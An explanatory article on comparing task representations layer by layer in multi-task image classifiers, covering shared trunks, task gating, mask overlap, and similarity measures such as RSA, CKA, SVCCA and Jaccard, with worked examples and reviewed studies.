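# How Similar Are the Representations of Different Tasks, Layer by Layer, in Multi-Task Image Classifiers?

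## What does it mean to compare tasks inside one network?

A multi-task image classifier is a neural network that assigns several kinds of label to the same picture. For example, it might take a photograph of a face and output both the person's age group and whether they are smiling. Each mapping from images to labels is a task. The network computes its outputs in a sequence of layers, so researchers can measure at each layer how similar the processing for one task is to the processing for another. Plotting these measurements against layer depth gives a similarity profile.

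People build such networks mostly for practical reasons. In *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding*, Vandenhende (2022) points to lower memory use, faster predictions and possibly better accuracy when the tasks carry complementary information. Face analysis is a common application. Qin et al. describe single networks that predict age, gender, identity and smiling. The CelebA dataset has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 facial attributes, and researchers often treat each attribute as a separate task. A face classifier with just two tasks, age group and smiling, is enough to show why comparing tasks is hard.

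### Layers, trunk and heads

A layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs new numbers called activations. The first layer takes pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of the one before. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of this literature, a layer consists of filters. Each filter slides a small pattern across its input and records how strongly each spot matches. "Unit" means either a filter or a neuron.

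In the face classifier, both tasks use the same layers for most of the way. These common layers are the trunk. On top of the trunk sit two heads, small output layers that belong to one task each. Researchers call this design hard parameter sharing. If $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $\ell$ on photograph $x$, and the trunk has $L$ layers, then the two outputs are

$$\text{age}(x) = f_{\text{age}}(h_L(x)), \qquad \text{smile}(x) = f_{\text{smile}}(h_L(x)).$$

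Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks. Errors on age and smiling therefore both change the trunk, while each head changes only in response to errors on its own task.

A representation is one layer's output over a set of images. Running 1,000 photographs through a layer with 512 units produces a table with 1,000 rows and 512 columns. Most similarity measures take two such tables and return a number.

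### One photograph, one set of activations

The problem is that each trunk layer has only one table of activations, because $h_\ell(x)$ does not depend on the task. The trunk computes the same activations for a given photograph whether the user wants the age group, the smile or both, so the "age representation" and the "smile representation" at any trunk layer are the same 512,000 numbers. Any sensible similarity measure therefore gives its maximum score at every trunk layer, and the score can only drop at the heads.

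The score would be perfect even if the two tasks had nothing in common, or if the trunk had random, untrained weights. It comes from how the network is wired, so it carries no information about age or smiling.

Designers also choose the length of the flat stretch. In *Cross-stitch Networks for Multi-task Learning*, Misra, Shrivastava and colleagues (2016) described the options for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which range from sharing everything except the output layer to giving each task its own network. They trained the splits in between for two pairs of tasks. Labelling every pixel by object class and estimating which way each surface faces both worked best with a split at the fourth convolutional layer. In the other pair, object detection did best with a split at the second layer and attribute prediction with a split at the sixth. So tasks differ in how much sharing suits them,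 even within a pair. But an activation profile for any of these networks would stay at its maximum up to wherever the designers put the split.

A profile with any other shape must come from a different set-up. Either the images differ between tasks, the trunk receives a signal about the task, the researcher compares the parts of a layer that each task relies on, or there are two networks. A low similarity score means something different in each case.

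### Different images for each task

Suppose the age labels come with one collection of photographs and the smile labels with another. Running each collection through the trunk gives two different tables of activations, and their similarity can fall at any layer. Two widely used scores, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), do not apply directly because both measure agreement about the same images. A researcher has to use a coarser measure, such as a comparison of average activations. A low score then means that the photographs differ in ways the layer responds to. If one collection were passport photos and the other party snapshots, the score would be low even with both heads removed.

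CelebA avoids this because every photograph carries all 40 labels. Şuteu and Şerban (2025), in *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization*, call tasks that share inputs single-domain and tasks with separate datasets multi-domain. With multi-domain tasks, a difference between the tasks can be indistinguishable from a difference between the cameras used for each dataset.

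Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, trained two networks on the same set of about half a million photographs, each overlaid with a three-letter label of random size, color and position. One network learned to classify the object and the text. The other learned to classify the object twice, into 15 broad classes and 234 narrow ones. Because the pictures were identical, they cannot explain differences between the two networks.

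The same confusion can arise when comparing separate networks. In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), one method of increasing the number of tasks two models shared also increased the number of images they shared. Another experiment, on the ColorShapeDigit800K dataset, held the images fixed while increasing the overlap in tasks. Models that shared more tasks still had higher CKA, which is fairly direct evidence that tasks shape representations apart from the data that come with them.

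### A task signal inside the trunk

Designers can also make the trunk's activations depend on the task, so that $h_\ell(x)$ becomes $h_\ell(x, t)$. The simplest way is to add an input that identifies the task. Another is to insert adapters, which are small task-specific modules, between the shared layers.

Şuteu and Şerban use a lighter device. Batch normalization is a routine step that brings each filter's output to a standard average and spread and then rescales it. They share all the filters but give each task its own rescaling, so that filter $i$ passes on

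$$\sigma(\gamma_{t,i})\,\hat{x}_i,$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the standardized output and $\sigma(\gamma_{t,i})$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns for task $t$. Near 0, the filter is as good as switched off for that task. One face now yields one set of activations for age and another for smiling, and with all of CelebA's tasks it yields 40.

A low score here means that the layer processes the same photograph differently depending on the task. This is probably closest to what most people would take the question to mean. But a gate after the second layer changes the input to every layer above it, so a low score at layer five may come entirely from differences introduced earlier.

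The amount of difference between tasks also depends partly on how fast the gates learn. Şuteu and Şerban set the gates' learning rate to 100 times that of the other weights. When the rates were equal, the gates hardly differed between tasks, and at 1,000 times they collapsed towards being simply on or off. Two labs could therefore train on the same tasks and photographs and get quite different profiles because they chose different learning rates.

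### Parts of a layer credited to each task

In a plain shared trunk, the activations are identical for both tasks, but the two heads may use them differently. For example, the age output might depend heavily on filters that respond to skin texture, and the smile output on filters that respond to the corners of the mouth. A researcher can test this by ablation, which means removing a filter and measuring how much performance drops on each task.

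Şuteu and Şerban compared tasks on CelebA inside an ordinary hard-sharing network. They removed one filter at a time, ran the full validation set, and recorded the drop in each task's score. This gave each task a list of importance values, one per filter. Two tasks count as similar when their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Scholte and colleagues also measured how much every unit contributed to each of their two tasks.

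Removing every unit in turn is slow. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, work with language models, which have far too many neurons for that, and use an approximation. If $\omega$ is a neuron's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the model's error on a task, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \omega}\,\omega\right|$$

estimates how much the error would change if $\omega$ were zero. In their tests of the method, the 10% of neurons with the highest values for a task counted as that task's neurons. Other researchers work with masks, lists of the weights to keep while setting the rest to zero. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) measures the overlap between the masks of different subnetworks, both for the whole network and layer by layer.

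A low score in this kind of comparison means that the tasks depend on different parts of the layer, but they may still depend on the same information. Trained networks often contain several filters that respond to nearly the same thing. If the age head uses one of these filters and the smile head uses another, the overlap is zero even though both heads use nearly the same information.

The attributions can also vary between training runs. Şuteu and Şerban repeated their ablation analysis on seven separately trained networks and compared the resulting rankings of task pairs. The average rank correlation was only 0.27, compared with 0.80 when they took importances from the learned gates. A few strong pairs, including "High Cheekbones" and "Smiling", were consistent across networks, but the larger groupings were not.

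### Separate networks

The last option is to train separate networks, one for age and one for smiling, show both the same photographs, and compare them layer by layer. Each network then has its own table of activations at every layer, so RSA and CKA work as intended. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) did this for 20 tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, using 500 images.

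When two tasks are trained in separate networks, a low similarity score means that the networks learned different representations, but the tasks may not be the cause, since networks trained on the same task can also differ. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), pairs of models trained on the same texture task reached an average RSA correlation of only 0.408. A score of 0.4 between an age network and a smile network would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing what two age networks score. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which studies tasks such as computing distances rather than image classification, also reports marked variation between models that differ only in their random starting point. Training on two tasks at once reduced that variation, and at the fifth layer, models trained on the same pair of tasks always scored at least 0.89 on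 CKA.

That last result raises another problem, because joint training changes the representations being measured. The multi-task models in *What shapes feature representations?* closely resembled the model trained on only the easier of their features, even though they had also learned to output the harder one. Separate smile and age networks are therefore imperfect stand-ins for the smile and age parts of a joint network, which may not have a distinct part for each task.

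### Similar features and similar readouts

Two tasks can also be alike in one respect and unlike in another at the same time. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, give a clean definition of the distinction. In their theory a task is itself a small network, the "teacher", which labels random inputs for a "student" network to learn from. The teacher has two layers of weights. The first, $\mathbf{w}$, turns the input into features. The second, $\mathbf{v}$, is the readout, which combines the features into an answer. For tasks $A$ and $B$, in the simplest versions of the set-up, with input dimension $D$,

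$$V = \tfrac{1}{D}\,\mathbf{w}_A \cdot \mathbf{w}_B, \qquad \tilde{V} = \mathbf{v}_A \cdot \mathbf{v}_B.$$

$V$ is feature similarity and $\tilde{V}$ is readout similarity. With weights of standard length, 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

Two tasks can be similar in the features they use or in how they read out those features. Telling odd handwritten digits from even ones and telling 0–4 from 5–9 can use the same features, since any features that identify the digit are enough for both, but the two tasks need different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features, but both could use the same counting readout.

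In the face classifier, the heads are the readouts. The age head and the smile head can have very different weights even when the trunk serves both tasks equally well, so a drop in similarity at the heads is weak evidence about the features. Comparing the tasks' labels is no more informative. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* compared the Taskonomy tasks by their labels and found that most similarity scores were low and that the clusters did not match the types of task.

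The trunk and heads are less separate during training, though. Lee and colleagues found that what a student network carried over from one task to the next depended on how similar the teachers' readouts were, even when the two teachers had identical features and the student had a separate head for each. They suspect that the readout biases which features the student learns. If so, differences between heads can affect what the trunk learns.

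### The reported pattern, and why it is odd

Leng and Xiong compared the weights of the neurons attributed to each task in language models. For some groupings of tasks, they reported that tasks were dissimilar in the first layers, similar in the middle layers, and dissimilar again in the last layers. This pattern has not been established in image classifiers.

The difference between tasks in the later layers is easy to explain. *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (2018) gives the standard account, which it credits to a 2014 study by Yosinski and colleagues. Early layers learn low-level features such as edges, which recur across datasets and tasks, while later layers specialize in their particular task. Layers close to a decision about age should therefore differ from layers close to a decision about smiling. *How not to Stitch Representations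 to Measure Similarity* (2024) starts from the same view.

But the same account wrongly predicts how similarity behaves in the early layers. If an edge detector is as useful for age as for smiling, the tasks should be most alike in the first layer and less alike in later ones. A similarity profile that starts low appears to contradict this.

Whether low similarity between tasks at the first layer contradicts the standard account that early features are generic depends on how the tasks were compared. If the tasks share a plain trunk and the same images, their first-layer activations are identical, so a low score must come from some other kind of comparison. If each task has its own dataset, the low score might reflect differences between the cameras. If the comparison uses masks or the neurons credited to each task, the tasks might have picked different edge detectors from a large and redundant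 supply. Those features could still be generic, because "generic" means that one task *could* use another's features, and a mask records only which ones a task did use. A low score would be much harder to reconcile with generic features if it came from networks trained separately on the same photographs, and if pairs trained on the same task scored high at that layer.

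## How is the similarity of two representations calculated?

When separate age and smile networks process the same photographs, each layer yields two tables of activations, $X$ from the smile network and $Y$ from the age network. Subtracting one table from the other would not measure their similarity, because training starts from random weights and the same edge detector may end up as unit 12 in one network and unit 300 in the other. The two layers may also have different numbers of units.

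Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they compared brain recordings with computer models. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed comparing how each system arranges the images relative to one another. This method doesn't require matching units between the systems, but the rows must be in the same order, so that row 7 is the same photograph in both tables.

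### Representational similarity analysis

RSA has two steps. First, for each layer separately, calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of images. With 500 images there are 124,750 pairs. Then correlate the distances from one layer with the distances from the other:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}\left(d^X_{ij},\, d^Y_{ij}\right) \quad \text{over all pairs of images } i<j.$$

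A score of 1 means that the distances between pairs of images in one layer are proportional to the distances between the same pairs in the other. The score can also be negative.

Both steps leave room for choice. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the correlation between their activations. It then compares the two sets of distances with a Spearman correlation, which uses only their rank order. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer object classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the copies on 1,000 images, using the square of an ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the second step. For the same networks and images, the average score between copies at the final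 layer was 0.44 with correlation distance and 0.74 with Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

The choice of distance also determines which changes to a layer affect the RSA score. With Euclidean distance, the score stays the same if the units are reordered, a constant is added to any unit, the whole layer is multiplied by one number, or the activations are rotated. A rotation replaces the units with mixtures of units but preserves every distance between images. Stretching a single unit does change the score, because it increases the distance between images on which that unit differs. With correlation distance, even a rotation can change the score, though Mehrer and colleagues found that correcting for part of this effect made only a small difference.

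RSA normally gives every pair of images equal weight, so it can miss agreement among nearby images. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with made-up data in which two representations arrange the images identically within each class but put the classes in different places. Ordinary RSA gives a similarity of 0.14, while a version that counts only each image's nearest neighbors, up to three, gives 1.00.

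### Centered kernel alignment

Machine learning researchers more often use CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. In the common linear version, the first step is to center each table by subtracting every unit's average over the images. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

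$Y^\top X$ has one entry for each pair of an age unit and a smile unit, and the entry is large when the two units' activations rise and fall together across the photographs. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the numerator adds up the squared entries for all pairs. Because it includes every pair, there is no need to decide which unit corresponds to which. The denominator compares each layer with itself in the same way, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

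This looks unlike RSA, but the numerator has a second reading:

$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}.$$

The entry $(XX^\top)_{ij}$ is the dot product of images $i$ and $j$ in the smile layer, which measures how much they resemble each other there. So CKA also measures the extent to which the same images are alike in both layers. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA is exactly the cosine between the two layers' full matrices of squared Euclidean distances, after centering each matrix's rows and columns.

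Reordering units, rotating the representation, adding constants or scaling every unit equally does not change CKA, but stretching a single unit does. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They disagreed with an earlier view that a score should ignore any invertible linear transformation, including stretches, on the grounds that the next layer could undo it and leave the network's behavior unchanged. Their first objection was that training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. Their second was a theorem showing that once a layer has at least as many units as there are images, a score that ignores all such transformations is generally the same for any two layers. Convolutional layers often reach that size. For example, a layer with 512 filters, each applied at 49 positions, produces 25,088 numbers per photograph.

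Another test used ten object classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different random initial weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, an older method. On Transformers, where all layers have the same width, every method did reasonably well.

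### SVCCA and "general" layers

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for directions that two layers share. It searches for a weighted combination of the smile units and a weighted combination of the age units that correlate as strongly as possible over the images:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xa,\, Yb).$$

CCA then finds the next best pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Because the weights can undo any stretch, CCA is invariant to all invertible linear transformations and has the problem with wide layers. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which each layer varies least, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that this step makes SVCCA invariant to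 fewer transformations than CCA. Rotation and uniform scaling still have no effect, but stretching a unit can change which directions are kept.

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, used SVCCA to define when a layer is general. Yosinski and colleagues had called a layer general if a network for another task could use it, and tested this by transplanting layers and training the rest of the network. Magill and colleagues reasoned that if a representation is useful for many tasks, training on any of those tasks should tend to produce it. They therefore called a layer general across a group of tasks if networks trained on any of them consistently learn similar versions of that layer.

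The networks calculated the electric potential around a charge, and each position of the charge was a separate task. The new measure and the transplant tests showed the same trends. Still, the definitions can give different results. For example, an age network might work well with a smile network's fifth layer even if training on age would never have produced that layer.

### Four photographs, two features

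A tiny example shows how far these scores can differ. Take four faces and two independent features, a raised mouth, $x=(1,1,-1,-1)$, and wrinkles, $y=(1,-1,1,-1)$. The first face has both features, the second has only the raised mouth, the third has only wrinkles, and the last has neither. Let each layer have two units. The smile layer represents the mouth at full strength and wrinkles at half strength, and the age layer does the reverse:

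$$X = [\,x,\ 0.5y\,], \qquad Y = [\,0.5x,\ y\,].$$

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations, could read both features perfectly from either layer, because the sign of each unit gives the answer. For CKA, the columns already average zero, and

$$Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

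The numerator is $2^2+2^2=8$ and each norm in the denominator is $\sqrt{17}$, so CKA is $8/17$, or about 0.47.

For RSA, the squared distances between the six pairs of faces are 1, 4, 5, 5, 4, 1 in the smile layer and 4, 1, 5, 5, 1, 4 in the age layer. Their correlation is about −0.04, so by this measure the layers are almost unrelated, even though both represent the same two features.

Changing the strength of the weaker feature from 0.5 to some other value $w$ gives a CKA of $2w^2/(1+w^4)$. The other scores follow quite different paths:

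| Strength of the weaker feature | CKA | RSA, squared distances | RSA, rank order | SVCCA (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.04 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A probe can read both features from both layers in every row except the last, where the smile layer contains only $x$ and the age layer only $y$. SVCCA falls from 1 to 0 because it discards the weaker feature, which accounts for just under 1% of the variance at a strength of 0.1.

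This is partly because there are only four images. RSA normally leaves out the zero distance between each image and itself, which matters a lot in such a small matrix. With 250 photographs of each kind of face and a strength of 0.5, RSA on squared distances rises to about 0.47, in line with CKA. But the rank-order version rises to about 0.8, so the choice of correlation still matters with 1,000 images.

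The scores are low mainly because CKA and RSA weight features by their variance, meaning how strongly each one moves the activations. Kornblith and colleagues show this algebraically for CKA, where each shared direction counts in proportion to the variance it explains in both layers. Duplicate units have the same effect as strong ones. If the smile layer had four mouth units and one wrinkle unit, all at full strength, and the age layer had one mouth unit and four wrinkle units, CKA would again be 8/17.

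Real networks have imbalances of this size. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by an easy feature and by a hard one, and generalized perfectly on both. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. If two layers represented only these two features, with tenfold imbalances in opposite directions, their CKA would be only 0.2. The bias can even reverse a ranking. In one of the paper's comparisons, networks trained on several hard tasks had lower RSA scores with other networks trained on the same tasks than with networks trained on easier tasks.

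Variance weighting also makes CKA insensitive to small changes in directions with little variance. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), adding a little noise outside the directions that explained 90% of the variance left CKA above 0.999. If a network stored the information for some task in those low-variance directions, CKA might not detect damage to it. In contrast, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that strong noise can suppress CKA between otherwise identical representations, even if the noise is irrelevant to the task.

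Harvey, Williams and colleagues (2024) give CKA and CCA scores a practical meaning by proving that they measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many possible things to read out. But this average can be low even when the readouts for age and smiling, the two that matter here, both work perfectly.

### Overlap between task masks

Task masks need a different measure. The natural comparison is to count how many elements two masks share. Jaccard similarity divides that count by the number of elements that appear in either mask. If the age mask keeps $a$ elements, the smile mask keeps $s$, and $c$ elements are in both, then

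$$J = \frac{c}{a + s - c}.$$

Suppose a layer has 100 filters, and the age mask and the smile mask each keep four, two of which are the same. Together the masks keep six distinct filters, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. They agree on 96% of all filters, but mostly because both discard the same 94. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer Jaccard similarity when masks are sparse. Random masks also overlap somewhat, depending on how many weights they keep.

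Unlike the representations that RSA and CKA compare, masks are comparable only when they refer to the same weights. If someone reordered the filters in one network, its activations would hold the same information, but its mask would no longer line up with the other network's. *One Loop, Two Gains* therefore compares masks only between runs that began from identical initial weights. *DiSparse* (2022) computes a mask for each vision task on one shared trunk, so the masks refer to the same weights, and measures their overlap layer by layer.

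The score also doesn't reflect how important each weight is, so a filter that is nearly essential to a task counts the same as one that only just made the list. Because redundant filters count as different elements, Jaccard similarity can be low where CKA would be high.

### Building a similarity profile

To get from single scores to a similarity profile, a researcher repeats the calculation at every depth. For separate networks, a sound procedure goes like this:

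1. Choose one set of images that neither network saw in training, and run the same images through every network.
2. Use the same architecture for each task, and record activations at the same points. Position within a block matters as well as depth: in residual networks, which have shortcut connections around groups of layers, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations taken just after a shortcut resembled one another but did not resemble activations from inside the blocks.
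3. Train several networks per task from different random starting weights. Ten age networks and ten smile networks give 100 age–smile pairs at each layer.
4. At each layer, also compare the age networks with one another and the smile networks with one another, which gives 45 pairs per task. This is the within-task baseline.
5. Plot both curves, with the spread across pairs.

The baseline matters because networks trained on the same task also become less similar with depth. The copies that Mehrer and colleagues trained were highly similar in the first layer, but their similarity fell to 0.44 by the last. The decline is not always steady. In ten copies of AlexNet, the average score fell to a low of 0.62 in the first fully connected layer and rose back to 0.84 in the layer before the output. Someone who compared a single age network with a single smile network could mistake such a dip for a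 difference between the tasks.

Magill and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. If $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between networks trained on the same task, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between networks trained on two different tasks, a layer's specificity for that pair of tasks is

$$\frac{|\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}|}{\rho_{\text{same}}},$$

which they average over pairs. It is 0 when changing the task makes no more difference than changing the random start. This correction can reverse the shape of a profile. Imagine that age and smile networks score 0.80 at the first layer and 0.55 at the fifth, while networks trained on the same task score 0.98 and 0.60. The raw scores suggest that the tasks diverge with depth. But the specificity is 18% at the first layer and only 8% at the fifth, so relative to the baseline the tasks differ more at the start.

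When the tasks share one trunk that receives a task signal, comparing age with smiling inside one network could give a higher score than comparing age with age across two networks with different random starts, just because both sets of activations in the first comparison come from the same trained weights. A fairer test compares age in one training run with smiling in another, and uses the similarity between age in the two runs as the baseline.

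Mask overlap also needs a baseline. *Break It Down* (2023), a study of language models, trained three masks per task on the same network and found that overlap at every layer was higher within a task than between tasks. The two figures are not quite comparable, though, because the within-task overlap is between single masks, while the between-task overlap is between the sets of weights that all three of each task's masks share.

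An RSA or CKA profile should stop before the heads' final outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that output units have fixed meanings, and that scores that ignore the order of units cannot account for them. For example, two smile classifiers that gave opposite answers for every photograph would get a perfect CKA score at the output.

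## How does similarity between tasks usually change with depth?

In most studies that compare tasks layer by layer, similarity is highest in the early layers and falls towards the output, as expected from the standard view that early features are generic. Researchers have found this pattern in separately trained networks, in fine-tuned copies of one network, and in the masks and gates of a single shared network.

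Much of the evidence, though, comes from dense prediction, in which the network outputs a value for every pixel, such as the type of object it belongs to. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture and can discard detail that dense prediction needs, so these results may not carry over to classifiers, especially in the late layers.

### Separately trained networks

*Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* makes the widest comparison, covering 20 Taskonomy networks, each trained on a different task. Most of the tasks are dense prediction, such as finding edges or the direction each surface faces, but two are object classification and scene classification. All 20 networks have the same encoder architecture, a 50-layer residual network, followed by a decoder suited to the task. The paper compares the encoders at each of their four blocks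 and at their output.

At the first block, every pair of tasks had a very high RSA score. The scores fell in later blocks, and at the encoder's output the tasks formed three groups of similar tasks: those about the flat image (such as removing noise), those about 3D shape, and those about the meaning of the scene.

The study had only one full-size network per task, so it has no within-task baseline. Networks trained on the same task also become less alike with depth, so part of the fall in similarity may not be caused by differences between tasks. But different random starts would lower the scores for all pairs without sorting the tasks into three sensible groups, so the differences between the groups probably come from the tasks.

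The pattern of scores was similar in much smaller encoders. When the researchers trained these on 14 of the tasks, using images of a single building, the scores between tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with the original ones. The scores were also somewhat useful for choosing which network to start from when learning a task. For 16 of 17 tasks, the network ranked first by RSA was among the five that worked best. Both results concern the encoder's output, so they support the late separation between tasks but don't test the early agreement.

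Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare networks trained purely for classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. They found that the early layers learned similar representations on the different datasets but the later layers did not. The two datasets differ in their images as well as their labels, so the late differences could come from either.

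Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that early layers need fewer channels than later layers to reach their maximum similarity. Similarity might therefore fall more steeply with depth in a narrow network than in a wide one trained on the same two tasks.

A later study held the images fixed and included a within-task baseline. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million pictures. Each shows one object at a random position and angle against a random background. Because the engine placed the objects, the researchers had exact labels for every picture:

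- the object's category, out of 117
- its identity, out of 548 object models
- its distance from the camera
- its horizontal and vertical position
- its rotation

The first two tasks are classification and the others are regression; none is dense prediction. Xie and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on individual tasks and on combinations of tasks, with several random initializations for each, and compared the networks' representations using linear CKA on 2,000 new images.

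At the first three of the four depths measured, networks trained on different tasks were very similar, and often at least as similar as networks that differed only in their random initialization. The specificity measure of Magill and colleagues would be close to zero in those cases. At the fourth depth, networks trained on different tasks were less similar. The rotation networks differed most from the rest, but their similarity to one another also varied a lot, so part of that gap may come from the random initialization.

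A second measurement gave similar results. Xie and colleagues trained linear probes to read an object's category from each layer. In the early and middle layers, which make up most of the depth, the probes did about as well on networks trained only on distance, position or rotation as on networks trained on category. In the late layers they did worse on the spatial networks, though usually still much better than on untrained ones.

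This is the best evidence that the tasks cause similarity to stay high and then fall. However, the pictures are synthetic and contain a single object, so they are very different from photographs of faces. The study also compared only separate networks, including some trained on several tasks at once, and not the parts of one network that serve different tasks.

Neither this study nor the Taskonomy one measured similarity at the first layer. Xie and colleagues measured it after the 3rd, 7th, 11th and 15th of 18 layers, and the first block of the Taskonomy encoders ends after ten layers. Both profiles could therefore start high even if tasks differed at the first layer and then became more alike.

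### Fine-tuned copies of one network

Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained network, which means they continue its training on their own task. In *ViT-Split*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of the small version of DINOv2, a 12-layer network that had learned from unlabelled images. They used two tasks other than image classification. One copy learned segmentation, which labels every pixel by object type, and the other learned detection, which draws a box around each object.

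In layers 1 to 6, both copies and the original network picked out low-level features such as texture and edges. In later layers, the segmentation copy, like the original, increasingly represented the meaning of whole objects, while the detection copy increasingly represented their corners and edges. This makes sense because detection requires placing boxes around objects.

This evidence is weaker than the CKA results because Li and colleagues judged how similar the tasks were by looking at pictures of one channel out of 384. They calculated CKA to compare layers within a network, not to compare tasks.

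A more basic problem is that the two copies are identical before fine-tuning, so every similarity score starts at its maximum at every layer. A profile taken afterwards measures how far each layer has moved from that point. High similarity in the early layers might mean that the same features suit both tasks, or just that fine-tuning barely changed those layers. Xie and colleagues' networks don't have this problem because they started from different random weights.

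Another result in *ViT-Split* suggests that the early layers may be less interchangeable than they appear. In Li and colleagues' system, several tasks share one frozen copy of DINOv2, and each task also trains its own version of the last few layers. For segmentation with the small network, performance peaked when they retrained three layers and declined when they retrained more. For detection, they retrained 11 of the 12 layers, and 23 of 24 in the large network. They attribute this to DINOv2's features being less suited to detection.

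If layers 2 to 6 did the same work for both tasks, detection probably wouldn't need its own version of them. The pictures show only one channel, so they may miss real differences. Retraining may also help for another reason, such as giving detection more capacity. Either way, the point at which features begin to look different is not a reliable guide to how many layers two tasks can share.

### Masks for classes and tasks

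Masks make it possible to compare tasks within one set of weights. In *Routing the Lottery*, the researchers gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own mask over a small convolutional network with about 126,000 removable weights. Each class is in effect a separate yes-or-no task, such as "cat or not". The procedure for one mask was:

1. Start from a set of random weights, the same for every class.
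2. Train the network on that class, with a balanced mix of positive and negative examples.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and repeat until enough weights are gone.

After this, the researchers trained all ten masked networks together. Where masks overlapped, the classes shared weights.

In classification, the average Jaccard similarity between masks fell sharply, from about 0.86 in the shallow layers to 0.31 in the deep layers. For two masks of equal size, this means that the share of weights they have in common fell from about 92% to about 47%.

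The masks of related classes overlapped slightly more than those of unrelated classes. In the shallow layers, cat and dog scored 0.89 and automobile and truck 0.87. In the deep layers, pairs of related animals scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for unrelated classes. To test this pattern, the researchers correlated mask overlap with the distance between class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. In the deep layers, the correlation started low and rose until pruning had removed about 55% of the weights. In the shallow and middle layers, it peaked earlier, at 20–35%.

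But depth affects overlap much more than the choice of classes does. The average overlap falls by 0.55 from the shallow to the deep layers, while at either depth the choice of classes changes it by less than 0.1 in the reported examples. Even cats and dogs have an overlap of only about a third in the deep layers. If the fall came mainly from classes needing different high-level features, one would expect cats and dogs to keep far more in common than cats and trucks.

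Something that affects all pairs equally may therefore account for much of the fall in similarity with depth. It could be mask density, since masks that keep more of a layer overlap more by chance, or ordinary variation between training runs. The study has no within-class baseline, such as two "cat" masks made from the same starting weights but with the training images in a different order. If two such masks also overlapped by only about 0.35 in the deep layers, the low scores between classes would be very weak evidence that the classes differ.

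The overlap between masks also depends on the amount of pruning. Most masks stayed distinct until pruning had removed 70–80% of the weights. Beyond that point, overlap rose sharply and accuracy dropped, a pattern the researchers call subnetwork collapse. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of distinct masks. The two changes happened together, but removing that many weights could have caused both.

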